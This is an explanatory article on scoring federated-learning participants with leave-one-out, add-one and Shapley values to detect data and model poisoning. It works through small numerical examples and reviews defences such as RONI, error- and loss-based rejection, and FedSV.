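# Detecting poisoned participants in federated learning with leave-one-out and marginal-loss scores

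## How a participant's effect on a shared model is scored

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which merges them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had mobile devices in mind, whose text and photographs are valuable for training but often too private or too large to upload. Companies have since used the method to train models together. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, cite MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project among competing pharmaceutical companies.

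The server cannot see or check participants' data, and a participant can send any update it likes. One family of defences therefore judges an update by its effect on the model. The server measures how well the model performs with and without a participant's update, and treats the participant as a suspect if the model performs better without it. These scores can be computed by hand on a small example, which also shows much of what can go wrong with them.

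### One round, and two kinds of poisoning

Training runs in rounds. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024), a paper about attacks on scoring methods, divides each round into three steps. First, the server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant then trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between its trained parameters and the ones it received. Finally, the server combines the updates with an aggregation rule and applies the result to the model, and the next round starts from this new model.

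The standard aggregation rule averages the participants' updates, weighted by how much data each participant holds, so a participant with a tenth of all the training examples gets a tenth of the weight. Other rules limit the influence of outliers. A median takes the middle value of each parameter across the updates. Krum, one of the earliest rules built to withstand attackers, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

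An attacker can produce a harmful update by corrupting the data it trains on or by altering the update directly before sending it. Pejo and colleagues call these data poisoning and model poisoning. The distinction matters little for scoring, because the server sees only the update, but the attacker's aim matters a lot. *FAROS* (2026) describes untargeted poisoning as an attempt to stop training from converging or to reduce the model's general performance. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants the model to err only on inputs the attacker chooses, such as pictures with a particular patch of pixels in one corner, and to work normally on everything else. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) includes good performance on the main task in its definition of a backdoor. Measuring performance on ordinary inputs is therefore an obvious way to detect untargeted poisoning,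 but not backdoors.

### Performance, and the data that measure it

All the scores are based on a performance function, $v$. For any group $S$ of participants, $v(S)$ is the performance of the model the server would get by aggregating only the updates from $S$. If $S$ is empty, the current model stays unchanged. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) gives the two usual choices for $v$, which are accuracy on validation data (examples held back from training) and the negative of the loss on those data. Loss measures error, so negating it makes a higher $v$ mean a better model.

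Minus the loss registers smaller effects than accuracy does, which matters because a single participant's effect is often very small. Accuracy on 2,000 examples moves in steps of 0.0005. An update that makes the model slightly less confident in every answer, without flipping any of them, changes the loss but not the accuracy.

Someone must hold clean validation data, an assumption that earlier work cited by Xu and colleagues calls impractical. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) suggests that participants could build a shared test set from synthetic examples. A small set is enough for some purposes. *Beyond Non-IID* (Xie, Su and Mi, 2026) used leave-one-out scores to weight each of 20 participants in training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 10 validation examples, the final accuracy dropped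 substantially, but with 50 it was close to the accuracy with 500 or 2,000. That result concerns the finished model, whereas accusing a participant requires an accurate individual score. Weights that are right on average over many rounds can produce a good model even if any one participant's score in any one round is mostly noise.

A server with no validation data can instead compare the direction of each update with that of the aggregate and give lower scores to those that diverge from it. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues object that the aggregate is a poor reference because it may already contain the malicious updates.

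### Three scores

The leave-one-out score of participant $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}(i) = v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all without } i).$$

A positive score means the model is better with $i$'s update, while a negative score means removing $i$ would improve the model, so $i$ is harmful by this measure. All later scores use the same sign convention.

The add-one score starts from the other end. The server applies $i$'s update alone to the current model and records the change in performance:

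$$\text{Add}(i) = v(\{i\}) - v(\text{nobody}).$$

Zeno, a rejection rule from 2019, ranks participants by a score of this kind, with a penalty for large updates. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues call their version "Include-One-In". It moves the server's model by only the participant's share of the average, which is $1/n$ of that participant's update when there are $n$ participants, so the scores are smaller.

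When $v$ is minus the validation loss, either score is a marginal-loss score. Xu and colleagues, who trace the term "marginal loss" to earlier work on participants' contributions, rightly object that all such scores depend on the order in which participants join. Leave-one-out treats $i$ as the last to join, when everyone else's update is already in the model, and add-one treats $i$ as the first. There is no better reason to choose either of these positions than one in between.

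The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced into game theory in 1953, averages over all of them. Imagine the $n$ participants joining one by one in random order, and note how much $v$ changes when $i$ joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order. Written over groups instead of orders, it is

$$\phi(i) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{v(S \text{ with } i) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

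The binomial coefficient counts the groups of size $|S|$ that $i$ could join. Dividing by it averages within each size, and the factor $1/n$ then gives all $n$ sizes, from zero to $n-1$, the same weight. (Jaramillo Velez and colleagues misprint the formula with the binomial as a multiplier, which gives wrong values.) Pejo and colleagues note that this is provably the only way of sharing out $v$ that satisfies all four of these fairness conditions: the values add up to the total gain, equal contributors get equal values, a participant who never changes anything gets zero, and the values for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the values for each measure.

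Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, applied the Shapley value to single training examples and found that low values effectively identify outliers and corruptions, though an outlier need not be corrupt. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (2020) applied the idea to participants and tested it on several tasks, including detecting adversaries.

The main obstacle to computing exact Shapley values is the amount of computation. They require $v$ for all $2^n$ groups, which is 16 groups for four participants and more than a million for twenty. In its original form, the Shapley value would also require the server to train a separate model from scratch for each group. The federated versions reuse the updates that participants have already sent in a round, so each group needs only one aggregation and one evaluation. Leave-one-out needs only $n+1$ evaluations, which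 largely explains its popularity.

### An example with one number

In a simple example, the model is a single number, currently 1. The validation loss is the square of that number, so the ideal model is 0. The server takes an unweighted average of the updates. Three honest participants each send −1, which would move the model to 0, and an attacker sends +1.

The average of the four updates is −0.5, so the model moves to 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. Without the attacker, the average is −1, the model moves to 0 and the loss is 0. If $v$ is the negative of the loss, the attacker's leave-one-out score is −0.25 − 0 = −0.25. Without one of the honest participants, the average of the remaining three updates is −1/3, the model moves to 2/3 and the loss is 0.444, so each honest participant scores −0.25 + 0.444 = +0.194.

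The Shapley value is easier to compute if $v$ is 1 minus the loss, because the empty group, which leaves the model at 1, then has a $v$ of 0. Adding a constant to $v$ changes no score. If the attacker arrives first, the model goes from 1 to 2, the loss from 1 to 4, and $v$ from 0 to −3. If one honest participant is already there, the attacker lowers $v$ from 1 to 0. With two there, $v$ falls from 1 to 0.556, and with all three, it falls from 1 to 0.75, as in the leave-one-out case. The four positions are equally likely, so the attacker's Shapley value is the average of −3, −1, −0.444 and −0.25, about −1.17.

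| Score | Attacker (sends +1) | Each honest participant (sends −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.25 | +0.19 |
| Add-one, whole update applied | −3 | +1 |
| Shapley value | −1.17 | +0.64 |

All three scores mark the same participants as harmful, but the amount of harm they assign varies widely. Nearly two thirds of the attacker's Shapley value comes from the case in which the attacker is the only participant. *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (2023) makes the general point that the more updates the server has already applied, the less another useful one can improve the model. Damage is diluted in the same way, so an attacker's Shapley value partly reflects situations that never arise in a real round, where the honest participants are always present.

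### Why a score below zero is not proof

An honest participant whose data favour the value 2 now takes the attacker's place. Its loss on those data is, say, the square of the model's distance from 2. It receives a model at 1, trains it, and sends an update of +1.

This is the update the attacker sent. The server has the same four numbers and the same validation data as before, so the leave-one-out score is again −0.25 and the Shapley value is again −1.17. Refining the formula can't help, because any score the server computes from the updates and the validation data must be the same in both cases.

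What can change the verdict is the choice of validation data. Suppose that the model is meant to serve all four participants, and that the server measures the loss as the average over their four data sets, three of which favour 0 and one of which favours 2. With everyone included the model stands at 0.5, and the average loss is (3 × 0.25 + 2.25)/4 = 0.75. Without the unusual participant the model stands at 0, which is perfect for three data sets and costs 4 on the last, for an average loss of 1. The leave-one-out score is now +0.25. The same update has gone from harmful to helpful by the same amount, and nothing about the participant has changed. (An attacker who sends +1 would profit from the switch just as much.)

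Xie and colleagues score participants relative to a target population. In their set-up, a server trains a model for that population using participants whose data may or may not resemble it, and none of the participants are attackers. They treat a participant whose score is zero or below as redundant or potentially harmful to the target, and the server gives it little weight. Honest participants can also rank last. In an experiment in *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (2026), the honest participant whose data differed most from the others' had the lowest Shapley values.

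### Leave-one-out compares participants with one another

An honest participant with suitable data can still score below zero because of the way an average changes when one member is removed.

Let $n$ participants send updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ with mean $\bar u$, all with equal weight. If the server removes participant $i$ and recomputes the average over the rest, the new mean is

$$\frac{n\bar u - u_i}{n-1} = \bar u + \frac{\bar u - u_i}{n-1}.$$

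So the removal shifts the model by $(\bar u - u_i)/(n-1)$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the validation loss at the aggregated model, that is, the direction in which the loss rises fastest and how steeply it rises. For a small shift, the change in loss is the product of the gradient and the shift, which gives

$$\text{LOO}(i) \approx \frac{g \cdot (\bar u - u_i)}{n-1}.$$

Under this approximation, the score depends only on how a participant's update compares with the mean update. A participant scores below zero if its update reduces the loss by less than the average update does, even if it does not increase the loss.

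The scores sum to zero over all participants because the differences $\bar u - u_i$ cancel. Unless all participants have the same first-order score, at least one must therefore score below zero in every round, even when there are no attackers.

In an example with four honest participants, the model is again at 1, the loss is its square, and the updates are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8. Each update would improve the model if applied alone. Together they average −0.5 and reduce the loss to 0.25. Without the participant who sent −0.2, the average is −0.6 and the loss falls to 0.16, so that participant's leave-one-out score is −0.09. The others score −0.03, +0.03 and +0.11, respectively. Two of the four honest participants are therefore scored as harmful because their updates moved the model in the right direction by less than the others did.

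The exact scores add up to slightly more than zero here because the loss is curved. For this loss, a removal that shifts the model by $d$ changes the loss by $g$ times $d$ plus $d^2$, and the square is never negative. Curvature can make the first-order formula very inaccurate. In the example with the attacker, the formula gives the attacker −0.5, twice the true score, because removing one participant in four shifts the model too far for a straight-line approximation. If the average update moves the model to the minimum of the loss, $g$ is zero and only the $d^2$ term is left. Suppose three participants overshoot by sending −2 and a fourth sends +2, so the average is −1 and the model lands exactly on 0. Whether the fourth update does harm depends on the other updates. Alone, it would have raised the loss by 8, for an add-one score of −8. But without it the others would push the model to −1,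 at a loss of 1, so its leave-one-out score is +1.

Because of the divisor $n-1$, the signal shrinks as participants join. In the example where one attacker sends +1 and the honest participants send −1, the attacker's exact score is $-4/n^2$, which is −0.25 for four participants, −0.01 for twenty and −0.0004 for a hundred. The score shrinks faster than $1/(n-1)$ because a larger honest majority also brings the model closer to the optimum, where the gradient is smaller. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, kept experiments to 4 and 20 participants because scores tend to diminish in larger groups. With 20 honest participants whose data were alike, the scores formed bell curves centred on zero, so a rule that rejected everyone below zero would have removed a large part of that group.

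The Shapley value behaves similarly but shrinks more slowly as participants are added. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) average the data themselves, with each example mapped to a vector, rather than model updates, but their result has the same structure. They prove that the Shapley value of one data owner among $I$ is close to a leading term with three factors: how much data the owner has relative to the average owner, a signal, and $H_{I-1}/I$, where $H_{I-1}$ is the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(I-1)$. The signal is the gradient of performance multiplied by the difference between the owner's average and the population's average, so this score also compares the owner with the others. The last factor shrinks like $\log I / I$. For a hundred participants it is about 0.052, compared with 1/99, or about 0.010, for leave-one-out.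 The Shapley value's factor is larger because its average includes small groups, in which one member has a larger effect. The proof assumes that the other owners are independent draws from one population, so it doesn't cover attackers who coordinate.

Not every leave-one-out score recomputes the average. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues define removal as plain subtraction: they take the aggregated model and subtract $i$'s share, $u_i/n$, without rescaling the rest. Their definition suits secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, because each participant can do the subtraction for itself. The first-order score then becomes

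$$\text{LOO}(i) \approx -\frac{g \cdot u_i}{n},$$

and the comparison with the mean is gone. These scores add up to the first-order gain of the whole round, not to zero. For the four honest participants above they come out as +0.05, +0.11, +0.17 and +0.24, all positive, and the attacker in the earlier example still gets −0.19. A participant who sends an update of zero makes the contrast plain. Subtracting nothing changes nothing, so its score is exactly zero. With a recomputed average its score is typically negative as long as training is making progress, because its presence dilutes the useful updates of everyone else.

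Subtraction gives a more sensible zero for accusing a participant, because a negative score means the update pushes the model the wrong way on the validation data, not merely that it helps less than average. But no server would deploy the subtracted model, since it has taken only part of a step, so the score does not measure how the group would have done without $i$. Papers call both the subtracted and re-averaged scores leave-one-out, but a threshold tuned for one is wrong for the other.

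### Attackers who hide one another

So far there has been at most one attacker. Suppose there are two, and either alone can cause the full damage, which we set at 1. Performance is then 0 with neither attacker and −1 with one or both.

Removing the first attacker doesn't improve the model, because the second still does the damage. The first attacker's leave-one-out score is therefore −1 − (−1) = 0, and by symmetry the second's is also 0. Both attackers look harmless even though the model is as bad as it can get, an effect called masking. The underlying weakness, which *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) states in general terms, is that leave-one-out overlooks interactions between participants.

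The Shapley value does better. In half of all orders, a given attacker joins before the other and lowers performance from 0 to −1. In the other half, it joins second and changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore −1/2, and the two attackers' values add up to the total damage. Each attacker's add-one score is −1, which also reflects the harm, but the two scores add up to twice the actual damage.

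Attackers mask one another only when their damage saturates, which does not happen with a plain average and a squared loss. With three honest participants at −1 and two attackers at +1 in the one-number model, each attacker's leave-one-out score is −0.39, worse than the −0.25 of a lone attacker, because the second attacker has pushed the model to where the loss is steeper. Accuracy saturates more readily, since a classifier that already does no better than guessing can get only a little worse when another attacker joins. Redundancy hides good participants in the same way. If two of them hold the same rare and valuable data, each has a leave-one-out score of 0, because the other still supplies that data. A participant with a score of zero may therefore have no effect, or may be one of several who do the same good or the same harm.

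### What the score settles, and what it leaves open

A leave-one-out score below zero means that the update made the model worse in that round, when combined with the other participants' updates, as measured by the chosen metric on the validation data. The score may not reflect harm that appears only in other rounds, alongside different updates, on other data, or under another metric.

A participant can score well on accuracy and still harm the model in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. An attacker can cause such harm deliberately with a backdoor, but it can also occur without an attacker. Pejo scored the same participants on accuracy and, separately, on their effect on the model's fairness, tolerance of random noise and resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Pejo concludes that the accuracy scores are largely unrelated to the other three,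 but the paper's figures are less uniform. For Shapley-based scores, 11 of the 32 rank correlations are above 0.1 in absolute value, all in tests with four participants. For leave-one-out with 20 participants and uneven data on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the scores for accuracy and adversarial resistance is −0.55, so participants who contributed more to accuracy tended to contribute less to resistance.

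The score covers only one training step, so it can also miss an update that does no immediate harm but makes later rounds go worse. How well one round's scores predict the next round's depends on the data. Pejo found that scores hardly varied between rounds on a table of census records, but varied noticeably on CIFAR-10 when participants had uneven data. Adding up scores over many rounds helps an honest participant whose low scores are due to chance, since chance variations tend to cancel out. But if an honest participant's data differ from the validation data in every round, their total falls as steadily as an attacker's.

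Several participants can also cause harm jointly. In the extreme case, called masking, each of their scores is zero. In a milder case, a group of attackers splits the damage so finely that each attacker's score falls within the spread of honest scores around zero. With a hundred participants, attackers have ample scope to do this.

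## Rejecting whatever worsens a test score: from spam filters to federated learning

Researchers defended spam filters by comparing a model with and without one contribution before anyone applied the method to federated learning. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter, and proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests emails one at a time and rejects those that worsen the filter's test score. RONI worked perfectly against one kind of attack in their tests. It helped that each attack email had a large effect on the filter and that the emails it joined contained no other attacks. Neither condition holds when a server applies the same test to a hundred participants.

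### A spam filter with and without one email

SpamBayes learns from emails labelled as spam or as legitimate mail, which its users call ham. It gives each word a spam score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

Here $s$ is the share of training spam emails that contain the word, and $h$ is the share of training ham emails that contain it. If the training set has equal numbers of spam and ham emails, the score is the share of spam among the emails that contain the word. The filter corrects the scores of rare words, combines the scores of an email's most informative words, and labels the email ham, spam or unsure.

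Nelson and colleagues assumed that an attacker can send emails that the victim's filter will train on, always labeled "spam". In a dictionary attack, each email contains tens of thousands of ordinary words, so the filter learns to treat ordinary language as a sign of spam. When such emails made up 1% of a 10,000-email training set, most users would have had no reason to keep the filter. In a focused attack, the attacker guesses the words of one future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing those words so that the filter hides the bid when it arrives.

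To test a candidate email with RONI, the defender draws 20 training emails and 50 validation emails from the existing pool. The defender trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the candidate, and counts how many more validation emails the second filter gets wrong. The candidate's impact is the average of this difference over five such draws.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 120 ordinary spam emails and 105 dictionary emails. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly recognised ham emails by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these figures separates the two groups without error. Half of the validation emails were spam, so the reductions are about 27% and 18% of the ham, and 18% is surprisingly high for harmless training data. A threshold of zero would have rejected ordinary spam too, and the researchers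 could choose one that worked only because they had seen both groups' scores.

The small training sets helped make the effect visible. If "meeting" appears in two of ten ham emails and none of ten spam emails, its score is 0. One dictionary email raises the score to 10/32, or 0.31, before any correction for rare words. With 500 emails of each kind and "meeting" in 100 of the ham, the same dictionary email raises the score only to 0.01.

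RONI failed against focused attacks because it gave their emails scores similar to those of ordinary spam. A dictionary email changes the filter's spam scores for words that occur in almost every message, including the validation emails. A focused email mainly changes the scores of words in a message that has not yet arrived, and the validation set may contain nothing like that message.

### A threshold learned from ordinary emails

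Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, ran a larger test, with training and validation sets of 100 emails each. They replaced the hand-picked threshold with one that the defender can compute without having seen an attack. They set aside 25 ham and 25 spam emails from the initial inbox, measured the impact of each, and rejected any candidate whose impact was more than three standard deviations worse than the median.

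The test again rejected every dictionary email, all more than five standard deviations from the median. It also rejected 2.8% of ordinary ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam. If impacts followed a normal distribution, the threshold would reject at most about 0.3% of ordinary emails, even allowing for separate checks on ham and spam. The actual rate was about ten times that, so either the distribution has heavy tails or 50 emails are too few to estimate its width.

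Even a 3% error rate matters when attacks are rare. If ten of an inbox's 1,000 emails were dictionary emails, the test would reject all ten along with about 30 innocent ones, so three out of four rejected emails would be innocent.

With no attack under way, rejecting these emails lowered the share of ham the filter recognised from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam it recognised from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some ordinary emails confuse the filter more than they help it. RONI therefore correctly identified at least some of the innocent emails it rejected as harmful, since it measures an email's effect on the filter and not whether an attacker sent it.

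RONI missed most of the emails used in focused attacks. It rejected 7% of them when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all, since a longer list of words overlaps more with the validation emails. Even then, the filter labelled 66% of the targets as spam and 13% as unsure. Suciu and colleagues later proposed a variant that measures only the effect on the targeted classification.

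RONI also made training about a hundred times slower in these experiments, because the defender had to train several filters for every candidate. And the filter may adapt more slowly to change, since the first examples of a new kind of spam can look harmful to a filter trained on the old kinds.

### Two rejection rules for participants

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, applied the test to updates. Their server holds a small validation set and knows an upper limit $c$ on the number of attackers. In each round it runs its aggregation rule once on all the updates and once more without each participant in turn. Error Rate based Rejection then compares the error rates $E$ of the two resulting models:

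$$\text{impact}(i) = E(\text{all}) - E(\text{all without } i)$$

The server drops the $c$ participants with the largest impact and aggregates the remaining updates. Loss Function based Rejection does the same using the validation loss instead of the error rate. The impact is the leave-one-out score with its sign reversed, so a harmful participant has a positive impact, and the server drops the participants with the lowest leave-one-out scores.

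Error-rate rejection derives from RONI. Fang and colleagues trace loss-based rejection to TRIM, a defence that Jagielski and colleagues designed for centralised training. TRIM searches for the subset of training examples that a model can fit with the lowest loss. Loss-based rejection also uses loss, but scores participants one at a time instead of searching over subsets. Checking every subset would be infeasible, since there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 participants out of 100.

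RONI differs from the federated test in what the candidate is added to. Nelson, Barreno and their colleagues added each attack email to a sample from an initial pool, so it was the only attack email present. A federated learning server has no such pool, so it compares each participant with all the others, and 19 of those may be colluding with the one being tested.

### The experiments

Fang and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. A hundred participants trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight for each pixel and digit, over 500 rounds. The attacker controlled 20 of them. The data were split unevenly, so that each participant belonged to a group for which one digit made up about half of the images. The server had 100 validation images, drawn at random from the test set, and was given the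 correct value of $c$, 20.

The server aggregated with the median, Krum or the trimmed mean. Krum here sums each update's squared distances to its 78 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. The trimmed mean sorts the values of each parameter, discards the 20 highest and 20 lowest, and averages the rest.

In every round, the attacker estimates which way each parameter would move without an attack and pushes it the other way. In this test, the attacker sees only the data and models of its own 20 participants and has to guess what the honest ones will send. Against the trimmed mean, it sends values that probably lie just beyond the honest range in the harmful direction. Against Krum, it builds one harmful update and surrounds it with 19 near-copies, so that the update has enough close neighbours for Krum to select it.

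The table gives the error rates that Fang and colleagues measured on test images, averaged over 50 runs. "Both" means the server dropped every participant that either rule would drop, which can be as many as 40 participants.

| Aggregation rule | Rejection | No attack | Attack built for Krum | Attack built for trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | none | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Krum | error rate | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
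| Krum | loss | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Krum | both | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | none | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Trimmed mean | error rate | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Trimmed mean | loss | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | both | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Median | none | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Median | error rate | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Median | loss | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Median | both | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

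Loss-based rejection fully reversed the attack on the trimmed mean, bringing the error from 0.23 back to 0.12, while error-rate rejection lowered it only to 0.21. With the median, loss-based rejection also restored the original error of 0.13, but error-rate rejection raised the error from 0.19 to 0.25. Neither rule protected Krum. With loss-based rejection, its error under the Krum attack was still 0.58, four times its error without an attack. Rejection raised the error in nine of the 18 combinations of attack and defence, though by only 0.01 in two of them.

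Fang and colleagues explain the increases by saying that the rules sometimes remove honest updates. They do not explain why the loss-based rule did so much better than the one based on error rate, or why both failed with Krum. The explanations below are inferences from how the rules work.

### What 100 validation images can measure

On 100 images, the error rate can change only in steps of 0.01, so removing one participant has no effect on error-rate rejection unless it changes at least one answer. All 20 attackers together raised the trimmed mean's error by 0.11 over 500 rounds, which means one attacker's effect in one round must be tiny. Even if an attacker's presence flipped one answer in every thousand from right to wrong, a set of 100 images would show no change about 90% of the time.

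Most participants would then tie at an impact of zero, and the server would still have to drop 20 of them. Some of the rest would be participants whose removal happened to change the classification of an image or two near the boundary between two digits. The loss avoids most of these ties because it reflects small changes in confidence. It was computed on the same 100 images, so the poor results of error-rate rejection show only that 100 images are too few for counting mistakes when each participant has a hundredth of the influence.

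RONI did not have this difficulty, because a dictionary-attack email changed the classification of about seven of its 50 validation emails. The defender could also choose the size of the training set to which the candidate email was added, and used 20 emails, but Fang and colleagues' server has to judge each participant against the full group.

The loss can pick out attackers even under these two aggregation rules, which limit the influence of extreme values, because an attacker can still shift the result. Suppose five honest participants send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for some parameter, an attacker sends 10, and the server discards the highest and lowest values. It averages 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives 3.5, whereas the honest values alone would give 3. The 5 stays in the average because the server discarded the attacker's 10 instead.

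If the server now leaves out the attacker, the result is 3. If it instead leaves out the honest participant who sent 5, it discards 1 and 10, averages 2, 3 and 4, and again gets 3. For this parameter, the two participants have the same leave-one-out score.

The median goes further in the same direction. With 100 updates, it lies halfway between the 50th and 51st values. Leaving out any participant above the middle moves the median to the 50th value, and leaving out any below moves it to the 51st. Leaving out an attacker who sends an enormous value therefore has the same effect as leaving out an honest participant just above the middle, so the two can't be told apart this way.

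The number of parameters makes it possible to tell attackers from honest participants. The classifier has 7,850, and an honest participant's values will be on the high side for some and the low side for others. An attacker's values are on the harmful side wherever it has guessed the direction correctly. In a related experiment with a neural network and the trimmed mean, the attackers guessed 76% of the directions correctly. The validation loss adds up these small, consistent effects, which probably explains why it could identify the attackers. The same reasoning suggests that error-rate rejection worked so badly with the median because leaving out one participant moves each parameter by only half the gap between two neighbouring values, which will rarely change a prediction.

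### Krum and the near-copies

Krum keeps a single update, so leaving out any of the other 99 participants usually changes nothing. Their leave-one-out scores are then exactly zero, whether the server measures error or loss. If the selected update came from an attacker, leaving that attacker out makes Krum select one of the 19 near-copies instead. Fang and colleagues placed these within a distance of 0.01 of the first one, so the new model is almost the same as the old one and just as bad.

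This is an almost pure case of masking. The model's error is 0.72, and removing any single participant does not improve it much. Measuring loss more precisely would not help, because the problem is removing participants one at a time. Removing the whole cluster would reveal the damage, but neither rule includes that comparison.

Dropping the participants chosen by either rule reduced the error to 0.48, the only clear case in which the combination beat loss-based rejection alone. It may have helped simply because it removed more participants, which in some rounds left too few near-copies for one to be selected. The attackers deliberately made their copies slightly different, because identical updates would be easy to spot. A check for suspiciously similar updates might therefore find near-copies that the leave-one-out score misses, though it would need to avoid rejecting honest participants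 with similar data.

### The cost of always removing twenty

RONI's calibrated threshold can accept every candidate, but the two rules for participants remove $c$ participants in every round, even if all of them are honest. In all nine cases without an attack, the error was the same to two decimal places with and without rejection, although the server had discarded at least a fifth of the honest updates each time.

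The loss of honest data is therefore unlikely to explain by itself why rejection raised the error under attack. A more likely cause is the growing influence of the attackers who remain. If the server removes 20 honest participants and no attackers, the attackers' share rises from 20% to 25%. With the median, 20 attackers who all send high values move the result to about the 63rd percentile of the honest values before the mistaken removals and to about the 67th afterward.

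Removing participants at random would not have this effect, because on average it would remove four attackers and 16 honest participants, leaving the attackers' share at 20%. The rise from 0.19 to 0.25 under the median suggests that error-rate rejection removed more honest participants than random selection would have. That could happen if removing participants with unusual data flipped a validation image, but the error rates alone are not enough to confirm this.

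Loss-based rejection also raised the error when the attack was designed for Krum but the server used another rule, from 0.15 to 0.18 with the trimmed mean and from 0.17 to 0.20 with the median. An update designed to be selected by Krum has to stay fairly close to the honest ones. Its individual effect on the loss may therefore be smaller than the ordinary differences between honest participants with uneven data, and honest participants would then fill the list of 20.

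Fang and colleagues gave the server the exact number of attackers, $c$, which a real server would have to guess. If the guess is too low, some attackers stay in the model, and if it is too high, the server removes honest participants in every round. They add that both rules slow learning from new data, because the server may mistake participants who bring it for attackers. Barreno and colleagues had the same worry about new kinds of spam.

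Even where the rejection rules succeeded, the test may overstate how well they work. The attackers targeted the aggregation rule and did not try to evade rejection, and they had only partial knowledge. An attacker who could see every participant's update raised the error of the undefended trimmed mean to 0.52, compared with 0.23 in this test. Fang and colleagues report no results for either rejection rule against that stronger attack.

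### Later comparisons

*Fortifying Federated Learning Towards Trustworthiness via Auditable Data Valuation*, a 2025 paper, criticises loss-based rejection for requiring the server to know the number of malicious participants in advance and to hold validation data, which may be sensitive. It also objects that the method leaves no record that a rejected participant could use to check the decision.

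The paper's comparison of running times omits Fang and colleagues' own rules but includes FedVal and FedCE, which it places in the same family. FedVal took about 670 seconds and FedCE about 650, compared with 485 for federated learning without any such check and 500 for Krum. The family is a loose one, though, and FedCE sets weights in the aggregate using contributions estimated from differences in gradient direction and from prediction errors, so its running time is at best a rough guide to how long the original rules would take.

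Zeno, a more distantly related add-one rule, has done well on accuracy. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) compares it with other defences on CIFAR-10, with uneven data and 20% of the participants malicious. Zeno averaged 83.1% accuracy over five attacks, compared with 83.4% for the paper's own method and 79.9% for the best defence that used no server data.

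Having data on the server did not guarantee a good result. FLTrust uses such data to train a reference model and gives more weight to updates that resemble the reference, but it averaged only 76.5%. Zeno may do better partly because it tests each update alone, so near-identical updates cannot mask one another. But three of the five attacks aim to cause particular errors, and such an attack can succeed without lowering the model's ordinary accuracy.

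## Filtering participants by Shapley value

Leave-one-out rejection failed to protect Krum because removing one of 20 near-identical attackers left 19 others who could do the same damage. The Shapley value also measures a participant's effect in smaller groups, some of which contain no other attacker. It averages that effect over every order in which the participants could join. If ten of twenty participants are malicious, each one joins before the other nine in a tenth of these orders, where no other attacker can mask the harm it does. However, the server has to evaluate many more groups.

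Early systems used Shapley values mainly to choose or weight participants. In 2021, S-FedAvg gave participants with higher values a better chance of joining a round, and in 2023 ShapleyFL used the values to set weights in the average. However, BatFL, a 2021 system for healthcare data, used them to look for attackers. Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut (2025) argue in *FedSV* that this earlier work left open how to compute the values with a reasonable amount of computation and how to decide from a value whether a participant is an attacker. Their method, FedSV, attempts to solve both problems.

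### One round of FedSV

Every participant trains the current model on its own data and sends the result to the server. The server then does four things:

1. It estimates each participant's Shapley value, with accuracy on test images as the measure of performance.
2. It combines the new value with the participant's running score from earlier rounds.
3. It sorts the participants into one or two clusters by running score.
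4. It averages the models from the higher cluster, with weights proportional to how much data each participant holds.

Participants in the lower cluster do not influence that round's model. The server can keep scoring them, so they can return if their scores recover.

The server estimates the Shapley values from a few random joining orders instead of all of them, so the estimates are noisy. Otmani and colleagues use three known methods to reduce the noise or the computation.

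One way to reduce the variance of the estimate is to follow each random order with its reverse, so that a participant who arrives early in one arrives late in the other. In the one-number model with three honest participants and an attacker, the attacker changes performance by −3, −1, −0.44 or −0.25, depending on whether it arrives first, second, third or last. Its true Shapley value is −1.17, so a single random order can be wrong by as much as 1.83. Averaging an order with its reverse gives either −1.63 or −0.72, so the error is always 0.45. The variance is about a third of what two independent orders would give, for the same amount of work.

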